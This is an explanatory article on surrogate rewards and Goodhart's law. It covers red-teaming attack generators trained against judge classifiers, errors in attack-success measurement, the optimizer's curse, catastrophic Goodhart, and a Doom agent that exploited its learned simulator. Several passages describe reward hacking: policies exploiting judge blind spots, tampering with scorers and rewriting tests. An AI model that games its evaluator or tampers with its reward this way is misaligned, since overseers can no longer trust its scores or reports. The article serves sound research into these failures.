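# Surrogate rewards in optimised attacks and other reinforcement learning: how a predicted score drifts from the true objective

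## What a surrogate reward is

A surrogate reward is a predicted score that an optimiser maximises because measuring the real quantity at every step would take too much time or money. Surrogate rewards are common in machine learning. Developers tune chatbots using models that predict which answer a person would prefer, chemists search for molecules using models that predict laboratory results, and security researchers train attack programs using classifiers that predict whether an attack worked. Maximising the predicted score raises the real quantity only as far as the prediction stays accurate, and the search tends to lead towards outputs for which the prediction is wrong.

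Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find its faults, provides an example. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for prompts that would make GPT-3-text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI language model, state obvious falsehoods. People can judge whether a statement is obviously false, so the team hired contractors to label 20,000 statements sampled from the model as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. Two people read each statement. The team used reinforcement learning to train a smaller language model, GPT-2-large, to generate attacks. In this process, the generator writes prompts, each prompt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Training requires a score for every new completion, which contractors cannot provide quickly enough, so the team trained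 five classifiers on the human labels and used the classifiers' confidence that a completion was false as the main part of the reward.

A control run showed how far such a score can drift from the true objective. Casper and colleagues replaced their classifiers with ones trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. The CREAK classifiers correctly labelled 78% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones in validation. The generator learned to produce toxic, nonsensical text, which these classifiers reliably scored as false. They had only two labels, so they could not mark text as making no claim. The team credits the third label, "neither", with making its own classifiers harder to exploit. The generator trained against those classifiers instead wrote prompts about American politics that drew answers on topics associated with misinformation.

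### From harm to a number

An expert's label stands in for the harm that worries a designer. The verdict of a judge, meaning a classifier or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded, stands in for the label, and the number that a training run maximises stands in for the verdict. Each substitution can add its own kind of error.

The expert's label depends on a definition of harm, which may be poor even if it is precise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of a rule that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful, which would be exact but worthless. They also examined a published benchmark of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, that seven were borderline and that two were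 clearly harmless. A high success rate on those ten prompts is therefore weak evidence of danger. Labellers also disagree with one another, and when they do, no classifier can match them all. Casper's two annotators gave the same label to 60.5% of statements and contradicted each other on 11.7%; in the remaining cases, one of them chose "neither".

The judge then adds errors of prediction. Casper's contractors marked 22% of the statements as false, while the classifiers trained on their labels marked an average of 30% of the data from the same sampling step as false, before any attack generator had begun to push on them. Such errors feed straight into the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, that the judge counts as successful. Let α be the share that truly succeed, TPR (true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR (false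 positive rate) the share of failures that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues then write:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right on 80% of the outputs from each, yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. The ASRs differ because the judge makes different mistakes on each model, with a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the safer-looking one, and 90% and 30% on the other. Judge precision, the share of flagged successes that are real, is lowest when real successes are rare, as they usually are when an attack generator starts training. If only 5% of attacks truly succeeded against a model, a judge with the 90% and 30% rates would flag 33% of outputs, and fewer than one flag in seven would be right.

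A judge may also become less accurate as the attacks improve. *Automated Progressive Red Teaming* (2024) reports this as a limitation of its own system, whose reward models tended to assess the target's responses less accurately as the attack prompts became more sophisticated. This is a case of distribution shift, in which the data a predictor receives differs from the data it was trained or tested on.

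The last substitution replaces the verdict with a training score, which is faster to compute and can take intermediate values. A yes or no doesn't show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding, so Casper and colleagues used the classifiers' logit, a number that rises with confidence that a text is harmful. That confidence doesn't measure how harmful the text is. They also added a bonus for prompts that differ from one another. When they left it out of a companion experiment on toxic text, the generator collapsed into repeating two words and elicited no toxic text. It also helps if the score takes little compute to produce. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) aims to do without a strong evaluator during training, and tries both Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the model under attack as judges. The second choice is risky because a model that fails to classify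 a request as harmful may misclassify its own harmful answer for the same reason.

### The quantities and their names

The true objective is whatever the designer wants to raise, such as the share of attacks that actually cause the harmful behaviour. A proxy is any stand-in for it, measured or predicted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\* − r̃, where r\*(x, y) is the true objective for input x and output y, and r̃(x, y) is the proxy. How the gap varies across outputs matters more than its size. A proxy that is five points too high everywhere still ranks every output correctly, so an optimiser loses nothing by following it. The proxy can mislead the optimiser when the gap varies so that a worse output outranks a better one.

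A surrogate reward is a score that a model predicts and an optimiser maximises in place of the true objective. AI judges and reward models fitted to human preferences both produce surrogate rewards. A unit test also gives a proxy for the true objective, but the proxy is measured by running a program and recording whether the result was correct.

Researchers check whether a surrogate has drifted from the true objective by comparing it with a gold score, the most trusted measurement available. How far the gold score can be trusted depends on the experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it came from a "gold standard" reward function on which the researchers had trained their proxies, so it was the true objective by construction. In Casper's experiment on toxic text, an existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human labeller. By its labels, the share of toxic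 completions rose from under 1% to an average of 31% once the generator supplied the prompts. That figure is more reliable than the training score, but the classifier can also be wrong.

The policy is the model or rule that produces the outputs being optimised. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) define it as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. In red teaming, the policy is the attack generator, and the model under attack is part of its environment.

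Optimisation pressure is how far a search or training run has moved towards high surrogate scores. Researchers often gauge it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)], summed over all outputs y

For example, a policy might have only two possible outputs, A and B, each with probability 0.5 at the start. If training raises A to 0.9 and lowers B to 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the policy always produced A, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the maximum from this starting point. Divergence grows faster when training favours rare outputs. If A had started at 0.01, raising it to 0.5 would produce a divergence of 1.61 nats. A large divergence therefore means that the policy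 now favours outputs it once seldom produced, and a surrogate trained on ordinary outputs will have had few like them in its training data. For this reason, designers commonly train the policy to maximise the average surrogate reward minus β times its divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

Best-of-n is a simpler form of optimisation that leaves the model unchanged. The user draws n candidates, scores them all with the surrogate and keeps the one with the highest score. Optimisation pressure increases as n grows.

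Chouldechova and colleagues show that repeated tries also change the meaning of an ASR. They re-examined a comparison in which one attack method had a single response per prompt and the other had the best of 392. A prompt that works on 1% of single tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Asking Llama 2 7B Chat the plain harmful questions 50 times each at a high sampling temperature, with no jailbreak, gave an ASR of 0.83. Repeated tries also compound the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, would record a success on 98% of tasks after 392 tries, even if no attack worked.

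### Three neighbouring problems

Some rewards involve no prediction but still misdirect an optimiser because they specify the wrong objective. The "hibiscus" rule is one example. Karwowski and colleagues studied this problem in small simulated worlds where both the true and the proxy reward were explicit functions, computed without error. Optimising the proxy hard could still lower the true reward. Fixing this fault requires a different reward, whereas more labels or a better model can reduce a surrogate's prediction error. The two faults often occur in the same system. Even a judge that perfectly predicts whether a chatbot refused a request is a poor guide to safety if refusal is a poor definition of safety.

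Tampering with the reward channel differs from exploiting a surrogate. An exploited surrogate runs as its designer built it but returns a wrong prediction, whereas a policy that tampers alters the scorer, its inputs or the record of its result. Wang and colleagues' survey places tampering at the level of the environment, along with rewriting tests and exploiting logging systems, and separates it from exploiting a judge's blind spots. Re-scoring the same output with an untouched copy of the judge would often distinguish the two, because an exploited judge would repeat its high score and a tampered score would disappear. By this test, text that manipulates a language-model judge into a favourable verdict counts as exploitation, and the survey also groups manipulation of the judge with exploitation of its blind spots.

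The word "surrogate" has a milder meaning in supervised learning. A classifier should make few mistakes, but the number of mistakes gives the training algorithm no slope to follow, because a tiny change in the model usually leaves that number unchanged. The algorithm instead minimises a smooth surrogate loss, such as −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If p is 0.6 in a two-way choice, the loss is 0.51 and the number of mistakes is zero. Both figures are calculated from the known label. Overfitting can still make the model perform worse on new examples than on its training examples, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) classifies overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law. Labelled examples held back from training reveal this difference easily, because the algorithm does not choose which examples come next, as a policy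 trained on a surrogate reward does. Karwowski and colleagues note that optimising against a learned reward amounts to a distribution shift, so a reward model's accuracy on its original test data is a poor guide to its accuracy on what the policy later produces.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist. In his 1997 autobiographical essay *Whither Now?*, he recalls work for the Bank of England around 1970 that found a stable statistical relation predicting the public's demand for money. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years, broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the relation allowed. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better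 interest rates. The relation for narrow money held up. In other countries too, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference, which said that a statistical regularity collapses when a government relies on it for control.

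In *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, Hoskin (1996) recast the footnote as a rule about measures and targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the rule its popular wording in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on university audits: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The evidence doesn't support so general a claim. Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of their simulated experiments, so the effect is common but far from universal.

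Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the true value of the chosen item tends to fall short of its score.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the relation between proxy and goal, sound in ordinary cases, no longer holds.
- Causal: the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, for instance by changing something that moves the proxy alone.
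- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that someone is using the proxy to decide.

These often occur together, and not everyone accepts the grouping. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant is only the error that comes with any imperfect correlation, whereas the term "Goodhart's law" should be kept for something unexpected. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the same variant the easiest to beat, by Bayesian reasoning, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it. Both claims can be true, because Bayesian reasoning can correct the estimate of how good the chosen candidate is, but the candidate's score remains inflated. Extremal failures are harder to foresee, because the data from ordinary cases may give no sign of them. The CREAK run looks like an extremal failure, since the classifiers were trained on claims and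 the generator was rewarded for strings that contained no claim.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* illustrates the causal variant with answer length. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and a policy trained on it will write longer answers that are no better. The adversarial variant can be confusing in red teaming, where the attack generator is by design an adversary of the target model but normally not of its own designer. The generator has been optimised for a high score, and it can defeat the judge without having a goal of its own or any representation of the judge.

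## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually overrated

Random error alone makes a surrogate overrate the candidate it ranks first, even if the surrogate is unbiased and nothing exploits it. Suppose three candidates all have a true value of zero, and the surrogate scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but an optimiser keeps the candidate with the highest score, and that score averages 0.85. With ten such candidates, the highest score averages 1.54, though their true values are still zero.

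Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, used this example to explain why business decisions tend to turn out worse than the analysis behind them predicted. Their proof assumes that the scores are unbiased, but the errors can have any distribution and can depend on one another. It compares the candidate with the highest score, k, with the one that is truly best, m. Since k's score is at least as high as m's and k's true value is at most m's, k's score overstates its value by at least as much as m's does. The scores don't affect which candidate is m, so m's error averages zero, and k's average overstatement cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that it is positive whenever the errors can lead to a wrong choice.

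The overstatement shrinks as the candidates' true values get further apart. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best candidate scores highest 73% of the time, and the highest score is too high by 0.54 on average. If they are −3, 0 and 3, the average overstatement is 0.07. The 2006 article gave 0.22 for the closer spacing because of an error in its simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* and noted that the effect was substantially larger than they had first reported.

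### The Gaussian case

Candidates in a real search vary in quality. Let V be a candidate's true value, X the predictor's error and S = V + X the score. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and have variances σ_V² and σ_X². A candidate with score s may have any true value v, as long as its error is s − v. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

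exp[−v² / (2σ_V²)] × exp[−(s − v)² / (2σ_X²)]

As a function of v this is another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. At the peak the slope of the exponent is zero, which gives v / σ_V² = (s − v) / σ_X². Solving for v gives

E[V | S = s] = s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

A candidate's expected true value is its score multiplied by the share of the scores' variance that comes from true value. This also holds for the highest-scoring candidate because, when errors are independent, the other candidates' scores give no further information about its true value.

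The best-scoring candidate can be overrated even when the predictor is unbiased. The predictor's errors average zero among candidates with the same true value, but they average more than zero among candidates with the same high score, because an overestimate is one way to get a high score.

If both standard deviations are 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and half of their variance comes from true value. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24. The winner of best-of-1,000 therefore scores about 4.6 and is truly worth about 2.3, while an optimiser that could see the true values would have found a candidate worth about 3.2. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

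| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As n grows, the winner's true value rises, but its score rises faster. An inflated score is therefore not evidence of overoptimisation, in which the true value falls. Scores can also mislead a designer who is choosing between surrogates, because a less accurate surrogate can give its winner a higher score. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the winner of best-of-1,000 would score about 10.2 but have a true value of about 1.0.

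*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that control robots. As n grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same formula and shows that it holds approximately for small, bounded errors of other shapes, provided the true value is normal. If such errors were the reward model's only fault, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score rose. In the experiments it eventually fell, so either the errors broke these assumptions or another of Goodhart's mechanisms was involved. The true values may also not be normal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts with a normal curve and found departures, particularly in the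 tails. Best-of-n takes its winners from the upper tail, so the figures in the table are least reliable when n is large.

### Correcting the winner's score

To correct for this, Smith and Winkler treat each score as noisy evidence of the true value. The analyst states a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the scores given those values, applies Bayes' rule, and ranks the candidates by their expected true value given the scores. In the Gaussian case, the analyst multiplies every score by the share of score variance that comes from the true values, which turns a score of 4.58 into an estimate of 2.29. If both distributions are right, the chosen candidate's true value will equal its estimate on average.

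The correction can change which candidate is chosen only when some scores are more reliable than others. If all are equally reliable, they shrink by the same factor and the top scorer stays on top. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, one of which is reliably labelled 50. The labels on the other nine have random errors of up to 19 coins either way, and the highest reads 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best choice. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general point that the top scorer can predictably be the wrong pick if reliability varies enough.

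The Bayesian solution requires distributions that are difficult to know. Ben-Haim (2019) presents the solution in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* and then asks where an analyst would get them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the guarantee of zero disappointment holds only if the analyst's prior matches the distribution that produced the true values. People who know little about those values tend to choose a prior that is too wide, which shrinks the scores too little and leaves some of the bias in place. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior for such cases, which pulls each estimate towards a weighted average of the overall prior mean and the mean of the scores at hand.

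Past data can sometimes supply the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for A/B tests, the randomised trials that companies use to choose between versions of a product. The versions chosen for launch often have inflated effect estimates, and the method uses the prior to shrink them. The designer of a surrogate reward could similarly collect gold scores for a sample of outputs and estimate the variance share from them. But that estimate would describe ordinary outputs, and the correction has to work for the highest-scoring ones.

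A prior is unnecessary if one predictor picks the winner and another, with unrelated errors, evaluates it, because the second score is unbiased. In the best-of-1,000 example, that score would average 2.29. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* applies this idea to Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state. The algorithm uses the same estimates to pick the best next action and to value it, so the values come out too high even if every estimate was unbiased before the update. Van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, which picks the action with one set of estimates and values it with another.

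### False positives over repeated attacks

A judge that answers only yes or no produces the same kind of selection error. Suppose each attempt at an attack truly succeeds with probability 0.001, and the judge flags every real success and 1% of the failures. The chance of a flag on one attempt is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.011. Over 100 independent attempts:

chance of at least one flag = 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰ = 67%

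chance of at least one real success = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

A team that counts a task as broken after any flag would report an ASR of 67%, seven times the true figure. The reported and true rates would be 10% and 1% after ten attempts, and almost 100% and 63% after 1,000. The gap eventually narrows, but only because real successes become common too.

More attempts don't make an individual flag more credible. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which concerns training models on their own solutions to mathematics problems, uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a flagged output is a false positive:

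P(false | flagged) = (1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

Here α is the rate of real success and ε is the share of failures that the judge flags. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so in the attack example the probability is 91% whether the flag came on the second attempt or the ninetieth. If the team stops at the first flag, it gets a working attack on about 6% of tasks, which is below 9.5% because a false flag often comes first and ends the search.

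Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect in programming, where a common method is to generate solutions until one passes a set of unit tests. This proxy is measured rather than predicted, but false positives build up in the same way. The researchers used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to accept solutions, and much larger hidden test sets as the gold score. Weaker models passed the original tests with wrong solutions more often than stronger models did. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this link and also found it on a third benchmark, CodeContests. Resampling raises the chance that some solution passes, but it can't raise the share of passing solutions that are correct. In many cases, a weak model's share was lower than a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt, so the weak model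 could not catch up however many solutions it generated.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each wrong one that passed. When this penalty was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Tasks that still have no passing solution after many attempts tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be false. An attack benchmark with tasks of mixed difficulty would presumably show the same pattern, with late flags less reliable than early ones.

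### Correlated errors

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. However, estimates for several ways of developing an oil field might all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and on average the chosen option's estimate is too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the average overstatement is zero.

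An error that raises every score equally can't affect which candidate wins. In the best-of-1,000 example, if half of the error variance were shared by all candidates, the winner would have an average score of 3.97 and an average true value of 2.65. The overstatement would fall from 2.3 to 1.3, and the search would find a better candidate.

The attack figures change even more. Suppose the judge still flags 1% of failures overall, but all its mistakes fall on 1% of tasks, where it flags every attempt. After 100 attempts per task, it would report success on about 10.4% of tasks, close to the true 9.5%. Running the same judge again would not reveal the mistakes, because it would repeat them. Correlated errors can also increase the overrating. If the errors go with a style of output instead of a task, every candidate in that style gets the same undeserved bonus, and selection will favour the style.

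### Heavy-tailed error

With normal errors, very large mistakes are so rare that an extremely high score is still good evidence of a high true value. It may not be if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error X above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, so e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. A normal error exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 10²³ draws, while an error whose probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ exceeds 10 once in 1,000. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error.

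*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Designers add the KL penalty to keep the policy among outputs that the reward model scores accurately. The paper proves that if the surrogate reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average surrogate reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

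To build such a policy, take all the outputs that score above some high threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Each of these outputs scores more than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(S > t)]

As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels this decrease. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero. For example, if c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the policy produces an extreme output once in 100,000 times. The divergence is then about 0.0003 nats if P(S > t) is 1/t³, and about 10 nats if P(S > t) is e^(−t).

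The true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true value is light-tailed, its average under any policy approaches its average under the starting policy as the divergence between the two policies approaches zero. The policy behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, and the rest of its reward comes from the surrogate's errors. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart".

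The argument needs a heavy-tailed surrogate reward and a light-tailed true value, but the error and the true value need not be independent. The result cannot occur with a bounded surrogate, such as a probability between 0 and 1. Bounding is a drawback when the true objective is itself heavy-tailed, because a trading program's clipped rewards would not reflect the full size of huge gains or losses. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. If the penalty is a fixed multiple of the divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, and the true value could still rise. They expect worse results if designers hold the divergence at a fixed level, but they support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

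When the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true value, they prove the opposite, that the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Without independence this can fail, even if the error has light tails and averages zero at every true value. In their counterexample, the true value is standard normal, and the predictor errs only on candidates with true values between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. A score of 8 then requires either a true value eight standard deviations above average or one of these mediocre candidates with an error of about four standard deviations, which is far more likely. As the required score rises, the candidates that reach it increasingly have true values just below 1, because they need smaller errors than other mediocre candidates. Their expected true value therefore approaches 1 instead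 of growing without limit. The paper mistakenly gives the limit as zero, but its point about independence stands.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) extends the analysis to best-of-n with a bounded true value. When the error is independent of the true value, the result depends on how quickly the probability of error falls far out in the tail. For normal errors, each extra unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so higher scores are stronger evidence of a high true value, and the winner's true value approaches the maximum as n grows. For Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the factor is constant and the winner's true value levels off. For heavy-tailed errors, an extra unit eventually barely reduces the probability, so an extreme score reveals almost nothing about the true value, and the winner's expected true value returns to that of a random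 candidate. If the errors are normal but vary most among the worst candidates, best-of-n can do worse than random choice.

In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues saw the true value rise and then fall for the heaviest-tailed errors. For one milder heavy-tailed distribution, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Steady improvement so far therefore doesn't prove that a larger search will do better.

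Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each model, and another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. Rewards looked approximately normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on the Llama text, but Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also ran an automated search for sequences with very high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the original policy of 13.35 nats, so the search found no evidence of a catastrophic tail.

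This is moderately good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart did not affect those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving them. Tails are also hard to measure. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the problem for the Hill estimator, a standard tool that Kwa and colleagues also used. It estimates the tail from the top K observations. The estimate is unstable when K is small, but a larger K includes ordinary observations that carry little information about extremes.

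Gui and colleagues looked directly for failures at the top of the score range, using public sets of model answers already marked right or wrong. Across 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, they found few failures, all in code generation. However, each prompt had only 32 answers, too few to show a fault confined to the top 1% of scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimisation in real reward models usually comes from dependence between error and true value, because outputs that earn undeserved reward also tend to have features that people dislike.

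## How an optimiser finds inputs the predictor gets wrong

Best-of-n search chooses among candidates from a fixed source. Training or guided search also changes which candidates appear, and can move them away from the predictor's training data. The predictor usually makes larger errors on these unfamiliar candidates, and selecting for high scores favours the ones it overestimates.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates resemble the training data and the other ten are strange. True values average zero for the ordinary candidates and −1 for the strange ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The predictor's errors are normal and average zero, but their standard deviation is 0.3 on ordinary candidates and 3 on strange ones. The predictor therefore correctly scores strange candidates lower on average. However, the highest-scoring strange candidate has an average score of 3.9 and an average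 true value of −0.5, compared with 3.4 and 3.1 for the highest-scoring ordinary candidate. Although strange candidates make up only 1% of the pool, one of them gets the highest score about 58% of the time. A training run would then make candidates like the top scorer more common.

### Extrapolation and exploitation

A predictor extrapolates when it scores an input unlike its training data. Such inputs can come from new users or random exploration, and their predicted scores may be too high or too low. Exploitation also involves selection, because the search arrives at an input as a result of the predictor scoring it too high.

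A designer with access to gold scores can tell the two apart by comparing how far the surrogate overrates different groups of outputs:

| Outputs | What contributes to the average overestimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary outputs, chosen at random | The predictor's general bias |
| Ordinary outputs with high surrogate scores | General bias and selection of random error |
| Unusual outputs, chosen without using the surrogate | General bias and extrapolation |
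| Optimised outputs | All of these, and any exploitation |

If the surrogate overrates the optimised outputs no more than it overrates equally unusual outputs from another source, extrapolation is enough to explain the error. A much larger overestimate for the optimised outputs suggests exploitation, if it is also larger than the overestimate for ordinary outputs with similar scores. In the example above, the average overestimate is zero for strange candidates chosen at random and 4.4 for the highest-scoring one.

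The unusual outputs in the comparison group need to be unusual in many different ways. Suppose the search has moved towards very long answers because the reward model overrates them. If the comparison group also consisted of very long answers, the reward model would overrate both groups equally and the test would not detect the exploitation. The comparison group could include outputs optimised against a separately trained predictor, but if the two predictors share a weakness, the test will understate the exploitation.

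### The monsters that stopped firing

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. Designers can train a policy inside it instead of in the real environment, much as an attacker can practise on a stand-in for the real target. The total reward in the simulator is then the surrogate reward.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a simulator of a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 consecutive games is above 750.

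The pair recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one neural network to compress each video frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. The policy was a linear rule with 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted these parameters to make the player survive longer in the simulator, without using the real game.

In early experiments, this search produced a policy whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing during some games. Sometimes a fireball began to form and the agent's movements made it vanish. Movement cannot do either in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the simulator was only approximate and could not even keep track of the number of monsters. The policy also received the second network's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the simulator generates the next frame. This made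 the simulator's errors easier to find and use than they would be for a human player, who sees only the screen.

The second network outputs a probability distribution over possible next frames, and the simulator draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the simulator is almost deterministic, and at temperatures above 1 it exaggerates the network's uncertainty. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game:

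| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | not reported | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | not applicable | 820 ± 58 |

Each trained policy's real score is an average over 100 games, and ± shows the spread between games. At the two lowest temperatures, the policies survived almost to the limit in the simulator but did no better than random play in the real game.

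The first of these two rows can be explained without exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did. The network represents the next frame as a mixture of distinct possibilities, and with so little randomness the simulator never jumped to the one in which a fireball forms. Any policy, including a random one, should therefore have survived almost to the limit. Ha and Schmidhuber did not report a simulated score for the random policy, which would have confirmed this. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because the result depended on how the agent moved.

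Added randomness helped partly because it let the simulated monsters fire again. It also made the simulator's errors harder to exploit. When the next frame is unpredictable, a sequence of moves that makes a fireball vanish raises the average score only if it works across many random continuations. Dodging the fireball works more reliably, and it also works in the real game.

At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game it imitated, and the policy scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the policy learned less, although its real scores varied less from game to game. The best setting made the simulator less realistic but harder to exploit, and finding it required tests in the real game. Choosing the best of five results on those tests slightly overstates the winning score, but the lead over a temperature of 1.00 is 224 steps,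 and the standard error of the winning score over 100 games is about 56. The table does not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

### Can a simulator be accurate enough?

Some errors will remain in any learned simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, they always leave something to exploit. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in the real environment, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and let Ĵ(π) be the same quantity in the simulator. The paper calls the simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

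J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Under this definition, the policy that is worse in reality scores higher in the simulator. Only the ranking of policies matters, so a uniform overestimate does not count.

The main theorem applies to sets of policies that contain at least one policy for which any small change to its action probabilities gives another policy in the set. On such a set, a simulator is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies matches the real ranking exactly, or all the policies have equal value either in the simulator or in reality. The theorem thus rules out a milder imperfection, in which some unequal policies are equal in the simulator but no pair is reversed.

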